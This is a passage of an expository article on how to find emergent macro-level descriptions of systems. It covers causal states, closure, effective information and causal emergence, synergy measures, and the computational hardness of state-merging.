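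The observables can also include unnecessary detail. Some liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules with interchangeable ends. If we record a molecule's direction as an arrow, which end it points to is pure chance, and we can drop that detail without losing any predictive power. The interval between measurements matters too. If we measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, each reading is useless for predicting the next, so all histories fall into a single causal state.

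Thermodynamics and hydrodynamics can both describe the same fluid correctly because they start from different observables. Shalizi and Moore hold that no choice of observables is inherently the right one.

But the observer in their story looks for new variables only when she notices memory in the record, and the record from the pump's leak sensor has none. She would stop at two causal states, "leaking" and "not leaking", and miss the difference between states 1 and 3.

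Shalizi and Moore say their account also doesn't explain why so many good macrovariables, such as energy, add up across the parts of a system, or why temperature is useful for almost everything when most macrovariables are useful only for particular materials.

### Emergence as predictive efficiency

Different observables lead to different causal states, so Shalizi and Moore also need a way to compare levels. They use A. Jay Palmer's measure, which divides E, the information that the past carries about the future, by the statistical complexity, C_μ. The ratio E/C_μ is the fraction of the stored information that makes a difference to the future. Under their definition, a coarser set of variables emerges from a finer set if both sets are causal states and the coarser one has the higher ratio.

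Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, where the only macrovariable that fluctuates is the energy. The energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, and each millisecond adds 4.4 bits of uncertainty, so E is 28.9 bits and the efficiency is 28.9/33.3, or 0.87. The microstate has an entropy of 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and each nanosecond adds half that many bits of uncertainty, so its efficiency is 0.5. The microstate's figure is relatively high because its forecasts cover a much shorter time. Over a nanosecond, the energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and over a millisecond, the microstate's would be almost zero.

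The interval can change the verdict, however. Take the Ehrenfest model with 100 molecules. For the microstate, with its 100 bits, each step adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of uncertainty about which molecule moves, so the efficiency is 0.93. For the count of molecules on the left, with its 4.4 bits, each step adds about 1 bit, because the count is almost equally likely to rise or fall. Its efficiency is only 0.77, so by this definition the count does not emerge, although it is closed. (Crutchfield's word for a coarser level with a lower efficiency is "submergence".)

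If we look at the gas only once every hundred steps, the order reverses, and predictive efficiency is about 0.23 for the count and 0.02 for the microstate. But nearly all the information the count still carries is about whether the next count will be odd or even. A variable that recorded only whether the count is odd or even would have a perfect efficiency of 1 at any interval, so a program that maximised predictive efficiency would select it over the count.

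### Finding particles without knowing what they look like

Treating a large system as a single sequence of symbols is infeasible, since even a row of 100 on-off cells has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. In *Automatic Filters for the Detection of Coherent Structure in Spatiotemporal Systems*, Shalizi, Haslinger and colleagues (2005) instead define causal states at each point in space and time. They test the idea mainly on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, each identified by a number.

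As in the Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so the only past events that can affect a cell lie in a triangle that widens with every step back. This triangle is called the cell's past light cone, by analogy with relativity. The future light cone is the matching triangle of events that the cell can affect. Two past cones belong to the same local causal state if they give the same probabilities for the future cone.

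To estimate these states, the program takes the observed past cones in random order and groups them into clusters. It compares each cone with the existing clusters using a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level. It puts the cone in the first cluster from which it does not differ significantly, or starts a new cluster if it differs from them all. Each cell then gets a score of −log₂ P, where P is the probability of its causal state, so rare states score high and appear dark in the resulting picture.

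Rule 110 produces a regular background crossed by moving particles, some of them over twenty cells wide. The program's output shows the background, which consists of common states, as pale and the particles as dark tracks. The same program, unchanged, also finds the particles of rule 54, although the two rules have completely different backgrounds and particles. Rule 54's particles include tiny ones that are just shifts in the phase of the background and are hard to see by eye. Researchers had previously designed a filter for rule 54 by hand, using a detailed understanding of its dynamics, but that filter would produce nonsense if applied to rule 110.

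The second filter in the paper measures sensitivity to interference. For each cell, the program tries every possible pattern in a patch around it, runs the automaton forward, and measures how much of the region that could be affected changes. A high score means the future depends heavily on what happens at that point. Researchers often can't use this method on experimental data because it requires rerunning the system with changes.

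Filters can reveal differences between rules 22 and 146, which both produce pictures that look thoroughly disordered. Filtering for sensitivity gives an almost uniform result for rule 22, which is chaotic everywhere and contains no separate objects. For rule 146, the same filter reveals regions separated by walls that wander over time. The complexity filter also finds these walls.

The two filters rank structures quite differently. The walls of rule 146 have low sensitivity, because the chaos on either side determines where they go, but high complexity, because predicting them takes more information. For rule 110, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.014. Shalizi and colleagues also study a two-dimensional automaton with four colours, in which rotating spirals spread over the grid. Sensitivity ranks the cores of the spirals first, then the regions they control, then the walls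 between those regions. Complexity ranks the walls first, then the cores, then the regions. The complexity scores come closer to what physicists would do by hand, since their correlation with an energy function that the researchers designed specially for the spirals is 0.69.

The filters also need some input from the user. For the sensitivity filter, the user has to set the perturbation range (the size of the patch) and the future depth (how long the automaton runs afterwards). If these are too small, the filter picks up fluctuations in the background, and if they are too large, the picture blurs and the calculation slows down. Shalizi and colleagues concede that it "may seem self-defeating" to need to know the size of the structures in advance. They compare the choice to adjusting a microscope and note that different settings bring out structures of different sizes. They used a future depth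 of 10 steps for rule 110 and 30 for rule 146.

The complexity filter has neither setting, but it needs a depth for the light cones. This is easier to choose, because one can deepen the cones until the states stop changing. Two steps are often enough for elementary automata, and the published pictures use three, but rule 41 needed a past of five steps. Deeper cones need more data because they have more possible patterns. A cone that goes back three steps begins with seven cells, which have 128 possible patterns, and one that goes back five steps begins with eleven, which have 2,048.

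A person also has to interpret the result, which is a score for every cell at every moment, by seeing that the dark cells form a track and recognising it as a particle. A program would need definitions of "particle" and "domain" in terms of the causal states themselves before it could list the particles and work out the laws of their collisions. Shalizi and colleagues leave those definitions as an open problem.

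### Three kinds of closure

The pump's sensor record was misleading because its causal states differed from the pump's. Rosas and colleagues base a theory of levels on such comparisons. They start with a detailed process and a coarser one derived from it, and consider two ways to forecast the coarse process. The coarse process's ε-machine groups coarse histories that give the same forecast. A second machine, which they call the υ-machine (upsilon), groups detailed histories that give the same forecast for the coarse process. The υ-machine therefore keeps exactly the microscopic distinctions that matter for forecasting the higher level.

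The higher level is causally closed if the two machines have matching states, so someone who wants to control it never needs to look at the lower level. It is informationally closed if its coarse history predicts its future as well as the detailed history does. This is the condition Atay and colleagues use, applied to whole histories instead of present states. Rosas and colleagues prove that the two kinds of closure are equivalent, even though causal closure requires the states to match and not just the amounts of information. If the coarse history predicts as well as the detailed one, the ε-machine's states predict as well as the υ-machine's. There is only one minimal set of optimal predictors, so the two machines' states must match.

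The third condition, computational closure, compares the ε-machines of the two levels. It holds if one can obtain the higher machine by merging states of the lower one. Coarse-graining the data and then building the machine gives the same result as building the machine first and then coarse-graining it. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure for any macrovariable that depends only on the present microstate. The converse fails, as the three pairings of the pump's states show:

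| Grouping | States of its ε-machine | States of its υ-machine | Informationally and causally closed? | Computationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3} | 2 | 2 | yes | yes |
| {1, 3}, {2} | 2 | 3 | no | yes |
| {2, 3}, {1} | infinitely many | 3 | no | no |

The second row describes the leak sensor. Its two-state machine forecasts correctly only while states 1 and 3 are equally common, so it fails if mechanics always restart the pump in state 1. Rosas and colleagues note more generally that starting conditions can upset computational closure but not informational closure.

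In the last row, the record shows only whether the pump is in state 1. This is less than a full description, yet predicting it takes infinitely many causal states, because the chance of returning to state 1 depends on how long ago the pump left it. That chance is 0.240 after one step away, 0.247 after two and 0.252 after three, and it keeps rising towards 0.259 without ever reaching it. The statistical complexity of this record is about 3.1 bits, almost twice the 1.6 bits of the original three states, so a bad coarse-graining can make a system harder to describe. A program with a finite record would never find all these states, and it would need roughly 26,000 examples of each of the first two to have an even chance of telling them apart at the 5 per cent level.

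### A lattice of levels

A system can have many closed levels. Rosas and colleagues show that these form a lattice, meaning that some levels are coarser versions of others and any two have a common level above them and another below. One of their examples is a walker on a network of tightly connected communities, say two with 10 nodes each and three with 20. The walker usually moves within a community and occasionally jumps to another. If all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another, one can predict the next community from the present one without knowing the node. One can also predict the next community's size from the present one's size, without knowing which community it is. Node, community and community size are therefore three nested levels.

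Some closed descriptions are empty, and the lattice of ε-machines helps to identify them. The parity of a ring of cells, meaning whether its number of 1s is odd or even, is empty under some rules but not others. Under rule 150, each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of 1s occur among itself and its two neighbours. Every 1 counts towards three cells, so the parity never changes and stores one bit about the system's initial state. Rule 60 applies the same test to each cell and only one neighbour, so every 1 counts twice and the parity is even from the first step on. Both parities are closed, but the ε-machine for rule 60's parity has a single state, which puts it at the top of the lattice with the description that lumps everything together. Pure noise is also closed and ends up in the same place because it has nothing to predict.

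This still doesn't identify a single relevant level. In the two-chamber gas, the count, its parity and the position of molecule 7 all have non-trivial machines, so the lattice keeps all three.

The most suggestive example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each of n neurons is on or off. The connections between the neurons store m patterns, where m is usually much smaller than n. Each neuron's chance of being on at the next step depends on its total input. Rosas and colleagues show that one can calculate every neuron's input from m numbers, each measuring how closely the present activity resembles one stored pattern. These numbers form a closed level, so one can follow the recall of a memory without tracking individual neurons. They are easy to find here because whoever sets up the network chooses the patterns and derives the connections from them, whereas a researcher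 working from brain recordings would have neither the patterns nor the connections.

Other examples rely on a convenient symmetry. For instance, the energy of a magnet is closed if rearranging its spins never changes the energy, but rearranging them can change it when only neighbouring spins interact.

For systems without a known symmetry, Rosas and colleagues suggest estimating the causal states from data, then using existing algorithms to find lumpable groupings of those states. They admit this is difficult for large empirical systems, because the ε-machines may be too big to estimate. They also warn that causal closure guarantees control only if the data describe the system completely. Otherwise, the causal states are only the best available predictors.

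Later work has mostly extended the theory. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats grouping histories into causal states as one case of a broader mathematical scheme, and *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses ε-machines to describe agents together with their surroundings. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering physics, biology and sociology, raises a more basic doubt, because it takes novelty to be the mark of emergence and finds it unclear how any of the three closures relates to novelty.

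## Can a measure of causal strength pick out the right level?

A system can have many closed levels, and closure alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) proposed ranking levels by the strength of their causal relations, which they measure by effective information. They choose the grouping with the most effective information. If that is the original level, they call the result causal reduction instead of causal emergence.

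Effective information comes from an imagined experiment. The experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often, however rarely it would visit some of them if left alone, and records its state one step later. Effective information is the mutual information between the chosen state and the one that follows:

EI = H(next state) − H(next state | chosen state)

Noise lowers it, because the experimenter then can't be sure what a given setting will lead to. It is also low when many settings lead to the same place, because the outcome then says little about which setting came before. Hoel and his colleagues have a coefficient for each problem:

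determinism = 1 − H(next state | chosen state) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n

Effective information is the difference between the two, multiplied by log₂ n, which is larger for descriptions with more states. If eight states each lead with certainty to a different successor, effective information is 3 bits, and any coarser grouping has less. A coarser level has more effective information only if it removes enough noise or degeneracy to make up for having fewer states.

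### A gain that depends on the weights

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, so it may stay where it is. Once in state 4, it always stays there.

If we set the system to each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, so H(next state) is 2 bits. The next state has log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty if we choose state 1, 2 or 3, and none if we choose state 4. The average is 1.189 bits, so effective information is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

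Suppose we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one group. The system then always stays in the group where it starts, so no noise is left. If we set the system to each group half the time, effective information is 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits more than before the merge. By the 2013 criterion, the coarser description therefore has the stronger causal relations.

But the two experiments used different weights. In the first one, the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 three quarters of the time, and in the second, only half the time. If we give the two groups the weights 3/4 and 1/4, as the fine-grained experiment did, effective information is

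−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) = 0.811 bits,

and the gain disappears. We can also produce the gain without merging anything. If we choose state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, the original four states carry exactly 1 bit.

The same holds for any process. If the coarse experiment is just the fine one with its states relabelled by group, its mutual information can't be higher, because merging states never adds information. So any gain in effective information must come from changing the intervention distribution, the weights that set how often the experimenter chooses each state. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, accept that overall effective information shows no emergence when the weights match how often the system visits each state. They say this was already known, and that the computer scientist Scott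 Aaronson also raised it as a possible criticism.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, defends weighting the states at each level equally. Someone testing whether a light switch controls a bulb compares "up" with "down" and doesn't weight the two positions by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. People do test switches this way, but equal weighting means that comparing levels by effective information involves a different experiment for each level, determined by the grouping under test. A program that maximises effective information is therefore partly searching for the grouping with the most favourable weights.

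### Ambiguous interventions and useful stories

Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee, who also objected to the equal weights, raised a separate problem in 2022. Hoel's method calculates a group's transition probabilities by averaging over the states in it, which can hide the fact that an intervention on the group is ambiguous.

The three-state pump shows how. Once we average, the closed pairing of states 1 and 2 has the same transition probabilities as the pairing of 1 and 3, which isn't closed. Effective information is therefore 0.125 bits for both pairings. It can't distinguish the pairing that supports reliable interventions from the one that doesn't. (The original three states have 0.201 bits, so in this case the measure would advise against merging at all.)

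Aaronson also complained that the theory is less radical than it sounds. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, he repeats what he told a journalist, that he had struggled to find anything in one of Hoel's essays that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute. In his view, everyone agrees that we should move to higher levels to make predictions and tell useful causal stories. Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

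In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Dewhurst argues that an account based on interventions supports only an epistemic form of emergence, one that concerns what we can know and explain. On this view, an intervention described at the higher level is more informative to us, but it doesn't follow that the higher level has causal powers of its own. A program that looks for good places to intervene could work the same way even if this is right. The problems of weights and averaging would remain, because they can change which grouping the program returns.

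### Do other measures agree?

Comolatti and Hoel asked whether causal emergence was a quirk of effective information. They examined a dozen measures of causal strength from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found that nearly all of them combine the same two ingredients. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), the probability that e follows c. Its necessity is 1 − P(e | not c), which is high if e rarely happens without c. For example, the philosopher Ellery Eells measured causal strength as

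P(e | c) − P(e | not c) = sufficiency + necessity − 1.

Some of the measures turned out to be identical. Three formulas from the computer scientist Judea Pearl match those of Eells, the philosopher David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng.

The test system had sixteen states in two groups of eight, and jumped from one group to the other at every step. Comolatti and Hoel varied how noisy the individual transitions were and how often they converged on the same state. They also tried three intervention distributions: equal weights, the observed frequencies, and "local" weights that cover only states similar to the actual one. Every measure showed causal emergence in some conditions, especially noisy ones. *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025), the journal version of the survey, reports the same result.

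The agreement of a dozen measures is weaker evidence than it might seem. The survey itself shows that the measures share components, so they don't provide independent evidence. The test system also favours the higher level, because its two groups alternate with perfect regularity however much noise there is at the lower level. A measure that increases with certainty will therefore score the groups higher when the noise is high enough.

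Still, the survey shows that some gains don't come from the weights. On Eells's measure, state 1 of the four-state process scores 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9 as a cause of being in state 2 next, because states 2 and 3 would lead there just as often. The group of states 1 to 3 scores 1/3 − 0 = 1/3 for the same effect, because state 4 never leads there. The group scores higher under any weights that give state 2 or state 3 some chance, since the system never needed to be in state 1 in particular. This is close to Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If we also make the effect coarser, and ask whether the system will be in the group next, the group's score rises from 1/3 to 1. This second rise is less impressive, because a larger set of states is easier to reach.

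### Sharing causation among levels

*Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, revises the theory as Causal Emergence 2.0. The revision divides effective information by log₂ n, so each level's score is determinism minus degeneracy. Hoel calls this score CP (for "causal primitives"), and it runs from 0 to 1. He also gives a version that uses average sufficiency plus average necessity, minus 1.

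The four-state process scores 0.406 at the fine level and 1 after grouping. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, it still scores 0.811 after grouping, so the score rises even when both levels use the same weights. Hoel presents this robustness as an advance on the old theory. One of his examples has eight states in two blocks of four, where the next state is equally likely to be any state in the same block. Effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 at the fine level to 1 after grouping.

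However, the information is the same in both cases. The eight-state score is 1 bit divided by log₂ 8 = 3, and the two-block score is 1 bit divided by log₂ 2 = 1. The four-state process also has 0.811 bits at both levels when the weights match, and its score doubles only because the divisor falls from 2 to 1. The new theory therefore no longer requires different weights to find emergence, but Aaronson's observation about information still applies. The version based on sufficiency and necessity is less vulnerable to it because it doesn't divide by the size of the description. Its score for the four-state process rises from 1/3 to 1 after grouping, whatever weights we give the two groups.

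The two versions behaved similarly in Hoel's simulations, but they can lead to different decisions about whether to merge states. Merging the pump's states into the closed pairing lowers determinism minus degeneracy slightly, from 0.127 to 0.125, but raises the version based on sufficiency and necessity from 0.14 to 0.16. The theory treats both versions as legitimate, so someone has to choose between them.

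The larger change is that the theory no longer selects a single level. Each level on a path from the finest description to coarser ones is now credited with the amount it adds to the score. For the four-state process, one path merges states 1 and 2 and then adds state 3 to them. The original level contributes 0.41, the intermediate one 0.17 and the final one 0.42. In the old theory, a winning macroscale could exclude the level below it. Hoel now divides the causal work among the levels, which he thinks deals better with Kim's exclusion argument. Dewhurst could reply that these are shares of a score, and that a higher score still doesn't establish a separate causal power.

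Hoel also uses the entropy of the gains to measure how evenly they are spread along the path, and calls the result emergent complexity. He compares two eight-state systems that both divide into two groups of four. In one, the states within each group behave identically, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the other, one state in each group behaves differently from the rest, which creates structure at intermediate levels and gives an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits. A high figure doesn't always indicate interesting structure, though. The path through the four-state process scores 0.87 bits out of a possible 1, yet its intermediate level merges an arbitrary two of three identical states.

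Hoel's version deals with ambiguous interventions by discarding groupings that misdescribe the original process. He imagines starting the system in every state, follows it for five steps, and rejects a grouping if its forecasts differ at all from those of the detailed process. This test of closure, applied before scoring, removes the pump's misleading pairing and so meets that part of Eberhardt and Lee's criticism, but the score itself does not remove it.

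In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel extend the method from one path to all of them. They keep a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping that can be merged to form it. One of their examples has five states: a source that the system leaves, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where it ends up. Only five of the 52 possible groupings meet this condition, and the one that adds the most is the natural division into source, cycle and sinks.

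Jansma and Hoel can also design systems with a single emergent level. They use rings of states in which the system stays put with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves to the next state. Merging only part of a ring adds nothing to the score, but merging the whole ring adds a lot. They used such rings to build systems with 877 possible groupings, only one of which adds to the score. In another experiment, they grew networks of 40 nodes and treated each node as a state. By varying how strongly new nodes preferred well-connected old ones, they could shift the gains towards finer or coarser levels.

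Jansma and Hoel say that the new theory answers earlier mathematical criticisms, such as Eberhardt and Lee's. Yet they no longer discard inconsistent groupings, because doing so made no significant difference to their results (they don't show the data). This brings back the problem of averaging, since the pump's two pairings still have equal scores. Neither pairing beats the pump's original three states, but if such a pairing did in another system, the method could report a level at which interventions have no definite effect. Jansma and Hoel also assume that the true transition probabilities are known, but they rarely are for a brain or an economy.

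### Information that only the whole carries

In 2020, Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and five colleagues proposed a measure that can be calculated from recordings, without interventions. They also use the term "causal emergence", but in their different sense, a macrovariable is emergent if it carries information about the future that isn't available from the parts taken one at a time.

The idea comes from partial information decomposition, which divides the information that several sources carry about a target. Redundant information is available from any of the sources, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from the sources together. For example, suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in different positions, and all combinations of positions are equally common. The position of one switch then gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the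 positions of both determine it.

Calculating every term soon becomes impractical, because the number of terms grows very fast with the number of parts. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. If V is the macrovariable, V′ its later value and X₁, X₂ and so on the parts, then

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ; V′).

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence in their sense, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive because the measure subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it.

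The result also depends on which observables count as the parts, even when the process and the macrovariable stay the same. Suppose the four-state process visits its states equally often, and let V record whether it is in state 4. V carries 0.811 bits about its own next value, V′. If two on-off switches encode the state, with both on for state 4, each switch carries 0.311 bits about V′, so Ψ = 0.19 and V is emergent. If four lights encode the state instead, one for each state, the fourth light is the same as V and carries all 0.811 bits. Each of the other lights carries 0.123 bits, so Ψ = −0.37.

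*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) reduces the double counting. Its simplest correction adds back the information that all n parts share, multiplied by n − 1. The paper estimates this shared information as the smallest amount that any single part carries, which is one of several competing definitions of redundancy. For the four lights, the correction adds 3 × 0.123 bits and brings Ψ up to zero, which is sensible because the fourth light alone does as well as V. For the two switches, it raises Ψ from 0.19 to 0.50. Further corrections handle information shared by smaller sets of parts, but they require more computation.

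Sas and colleagues tried this on simulated flocks of ten "boids", which steer towards the group, line up with their neighbours and avoid collisions. They used the flock's centre of mass as the macrovariable. The table gives values of Ψ averaged over 20 runs.

| Strength of avoidance | Behaviour | Ψ, uncorrected | Ψ, simplest correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rigid circling | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | loose, changing flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
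| 0.2 | almost random | 0.34 | barely changed |

The boids in the rigid flock move so similarly that the uncorrected measure subtracts the same information many times. With all the corrections applied, the rigid flock scores higher than the loose one, which reverses the ranking in the table. Sas and colleagues say they need more simulations to draw a firm conclusion. Until then, which flock ranks as most emergent will depend on how many corrections the user applies.

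They also analysed films of six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, swimming in a tank. They expected a positive Ψ because the fish visibly swam as a school. The average Ψ was −0.01 without correction and 0.98 with the simplest correction, so the new estimator can confirm a good candidate that the old one missed. But the researchers had chosen the centre of mass as the macrovariable in advance, so the study doesn't show that a program could have found it.

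Hoel objects that measures like Ψ depend on how much the data happen to vary. Suppose each component in a ring copies its neighbour. If they all start in the same state every time, nothing varies and the mutual information is zero, even though each component completely determines the next. This is a serious objection to Ψ as a measure of causal strength, but it matters less if the goal is only to forecast the system under its usual conditions.

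### Macrovariables with their own dynamics

In *Dynamical independence* (2023), Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth search for macrovariables that are informationally closed over whole histories, and call them dynamically independent. They measure departures from closure by transfer entropy, the number of bits by which the detailed system's history would improve a forecast based on the macrovariable's own history. They try to minimize this number.

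They work out the search for linear systems, where each macrovariable is a weighted sum of the measured quantities. Suppose two quantities follow

x′ = 0.5x + 0.3y + noise

y′ = 0.3x + 0.5y + noise,

where the two noises are independent and equally strong. On its own, x isn't dynamically independent, because the history of y would improve its forecast by about 0.08 bits per step. But the sum x + y follows a rule of its own. Adding the equations shows that its next value is 0.8 times its present value, plus noise. A program can start with any weighted sum and adjust the weights until the transfer entropy reaches zero. This makes the method more useful for discovery than Ψ, which only tests a macrovariable that somebody has proposed.

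The search could also end at the difference x − y, whose next value is 0.2 times its present value, plus noise. Both variables pass perfectly, so dynamical independence, like other tests of closure, can't determine which of the two is relevant. Hoel makes the related complaint that closure in general identifies valid summaries of a system but doesn't measure what a level contributes causally.

### Learning the coarse-graining

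Jiang Zhang's group in Beijing trains neural networks to find the coarse-graining from data. The original version, the Neural Information Squeezer (2022), has an encoder that reversibly turns the measured quantities into an equal number of new ones. It keeps a few of these as macrovariables and drops the rest. Another network predicts the macrovariables one step ahead. To turn that prediction into a forecast of the whole system, the program replaces the dropped quantities with random numbers and runs the encoder backwards. Training adjusts both networks to make the forecast more accurate.

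Accurate forecasts don't guarantee high effective information, so a later version (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*) is designed to maximize it while keeping forecasting error below a limit. The program gives rare macrostates extra weight to imitate an experiment that sets the system to each macrostate equally often. It also trains a network to infer the present macrostate from the next one, which is possible only if different macrostates have different effects.

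Yang, Wang and colleagues applied this to brain scans of people watching film clips and found that a single macrovariable could represent the activity, though someone still has to work out what that variable stands for. *Consilience in Causation* cites the work as an example of finding macroscales in brain data and in simulated flocks.

The method also has the problem of weights, and the problem is worse for continuous variables because the meaning of "equally often" depends on the scale. Weighting all temperatures equally does not weight all logarithms of temperature equally, although the two variables carry the same information. A researcher has to choose the range and the scale before the program can estimate effective information.

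Zhang's group has also found a way to estimate the available gain without trying any groupings. It uses the singular values of the table of transition probabilities, which measure how strongly the table stretches or shrinks different patterns of input. Hoel adapts this by discarding the largest value, then subtracting the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. For the four-state process, the values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, which equals the gain in sufficiency plus necessity from merging states 1 to 3. A researcher can use the estimate to decide whether a search is worth the effort, but not to choose which states to merge.

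### Different inputs and different answers

The methods differ in how much a person must supply before they can run.

| Method | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective information (2013) | all transition probabilities | the grouping with the highest score |
| Causal Emergence 2.0 | all transition probabilities, and a path or a rule for choosing one | how much each level on the path adds |
| The extension by Jansma and Hoel | all transition probabilities | every grouping that beats all finer versions of itself |
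| Ψ | recordings of the parts, a candidate macrovariable and, for the corrections, a definition of redundancy | a score for that candidate |
| Dynamical independence | recordings, a type of model and the number of macrovariables | the macrovariables that depend least on the rest of the system |
| Learned coarse-graining | recordings, the number of macrovariables and a limit on error | a coarse-graining, a forecasting rule and an estimate of effective information |

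They also differ on which level is best. The two-chamber gas with 100 molecules is a useful test because physicists already know that the number of molecules on the left is a good macrovariable. We can calculate exact or nearly exact scores for four descriptions, using equilibrium frequencies for Ψ and determinism minus degeneracy for CP.

| Description | Effective information (bits) | CP | Ψ (bits) | Dynamically independent? |
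|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of every molecule | 93.4 | 0.93 | 1.4 | yes |
| Count on the left | 5.9 | 0.89 | 2.7 | yes |
| Whether the count is odd or even | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Chamber of molecule 7 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | yes |

Effective information is highest for the full list of molecules. CP is highest for whether the count is odd or even, which gets a perfect score. All four descriptions qualify as dynamically independent. Only Ψ is highest for the count, and that is because someone included the count among the candidates and treated each molecule as a part.

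## How hard is the search, and can it be impossible?

Finding a higher-level description can be easy, hard or impossible, depending on what we ask for. If we know a system's transition probabilities exactly, a standard method quickly finds the coarsest closed grouping that keeps the distinctions we care about. If we allow small errors and want as few groups as possible, nobody knows a method that is always fast. If we want the shortest possible description of any kind, no algorithm can always find it.

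### Splitting groups only when necessary

Partition refinement starts with a grouping of states that is usually too coarse and splits it only where necessary. The user supplies this first grouping, which contains the distinctions that the final description must keep. The program then separates states in the same group that have different total probabilities of moving to some group. It repeats this step until the grouping passes Kemeny and Snell's test for lumpability.

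For example, the two-chamber gas with four molecules has 16 microstates. If we only want to know whether all four molecules are on the left, the first grouping puts the all-left microstate in one group and the other 15 in another. Four of the 15 have three molecules on the left, so they can reach the all-left state in one step, with probability 1/4. The rest can't, so the program splits the four off. It next splits off the six microstates with two molecules on the left, because they can reach the new group in one step with probability 1/2. One more split separates the four microstates with one molecule on the left from the one with none. The program has now grouped the microstates by the number of molecules on the left, without being instructed to count them.

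The result is always the coarsest closed grouping that keeps the user's distinctions. At the start, each group in any closed grouping that keeps these distinctions lies entirely inside one of the program's groups. While this remains true, two states in the same closed group have the same probability of moving to each of the program's groups, so the program never separates them. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) uses the same kind of argument for a related condition, based on the probabilities of entering a state instead of leaving it.

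The method is also fast. For a process with n states and m possible transitions, the algorithm in *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) takes time proportional to (m + n) log n, which matches the best earlier algorithm. For a process with a million states and ten million transitions, that is a few hundred million basic steps, up to a constant factor.

But the answer depends heavily on the first grouping, because the user has to say what is relevant and the program then works out what else is needed to predict it. If the user doesn't ask for any distinctions, the program starts with all the states in a single group, finds that this is closed, and stops. If the pump's maintenance crew ask it to distinguish leaks, it returns the full list of three states. If someone asks it to distinguish odd from even numbers of molecules on the left, it returns only that distinction.

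The speed is also measured against the number of microstates, not the number of parts. A gas of 100 molecules has about 10³⁰ microstates, so no computer could store the table. To handle such a system, a program has to exploit some regularity in the rule, for example that it treats all molecules alike.

### Allowing small errors

Exact refinement works badly with estimated probabilities, because it separates states even if their estimates differ only by noise. A program can instead merge states whose probabilities are close enough, but closeness alone doesn't determine the groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, a state that leaves its group with probability 0.20 matches one with 0.24, which matches one with 0.28, but the first doesn't match the third. The program has to choose which pair to merge, and it can choose badly. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (Kiefer and Tang, 2021) gives an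 example in which two merges look equally good, but one requires adjusting the probabilities by only ε and the other by at least 1/4 + ε.

Kiefer and Tang asked how hard it is to make the best choices. They let the program change each state's probabilities by a total of at most ε, and prove that deciding whether the changed process can have an exact grouping with k groups is NP-complete. One can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method that always finds one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. The problem is hard even when k is five.

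The proof turns the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target into a Markov process. For example, some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11, but none add up to 12. Each number becomes a state halfway between two other states, so a small adjustment lets it merge with either. The process can be reduced to five groups of states only if the numbers on one side add up to the target. With n numbers, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign them to the two sides.

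The best small model may not come from merging similar states. In *On the Metric-based Approximate Minimization of Markov Chains*, Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2018) look for the process with at most k states that is closest to a given one, on a distance scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, merging the two most similar states gives a five-state model at least 1/4 away from the original, but another five-state model is only 1/6 away. They prove that finding the closest model is NP-hard too, and report that the best general-purpose solvers they tried failed on processes with more than five states. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) proves that even deciding whether two given processes are approximately equivalent is NP-complete under two versions of approximate equivalence.

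These results cover the worst cases, and the systems that scientists study may be easier. Kiefer and Tang also give fast algorithms that limit the error but don't guarantee the fewest groups. When they slightly changed the probabilities in some standard test models, these algorithms recovered the original groupings.

### The shortest description of all

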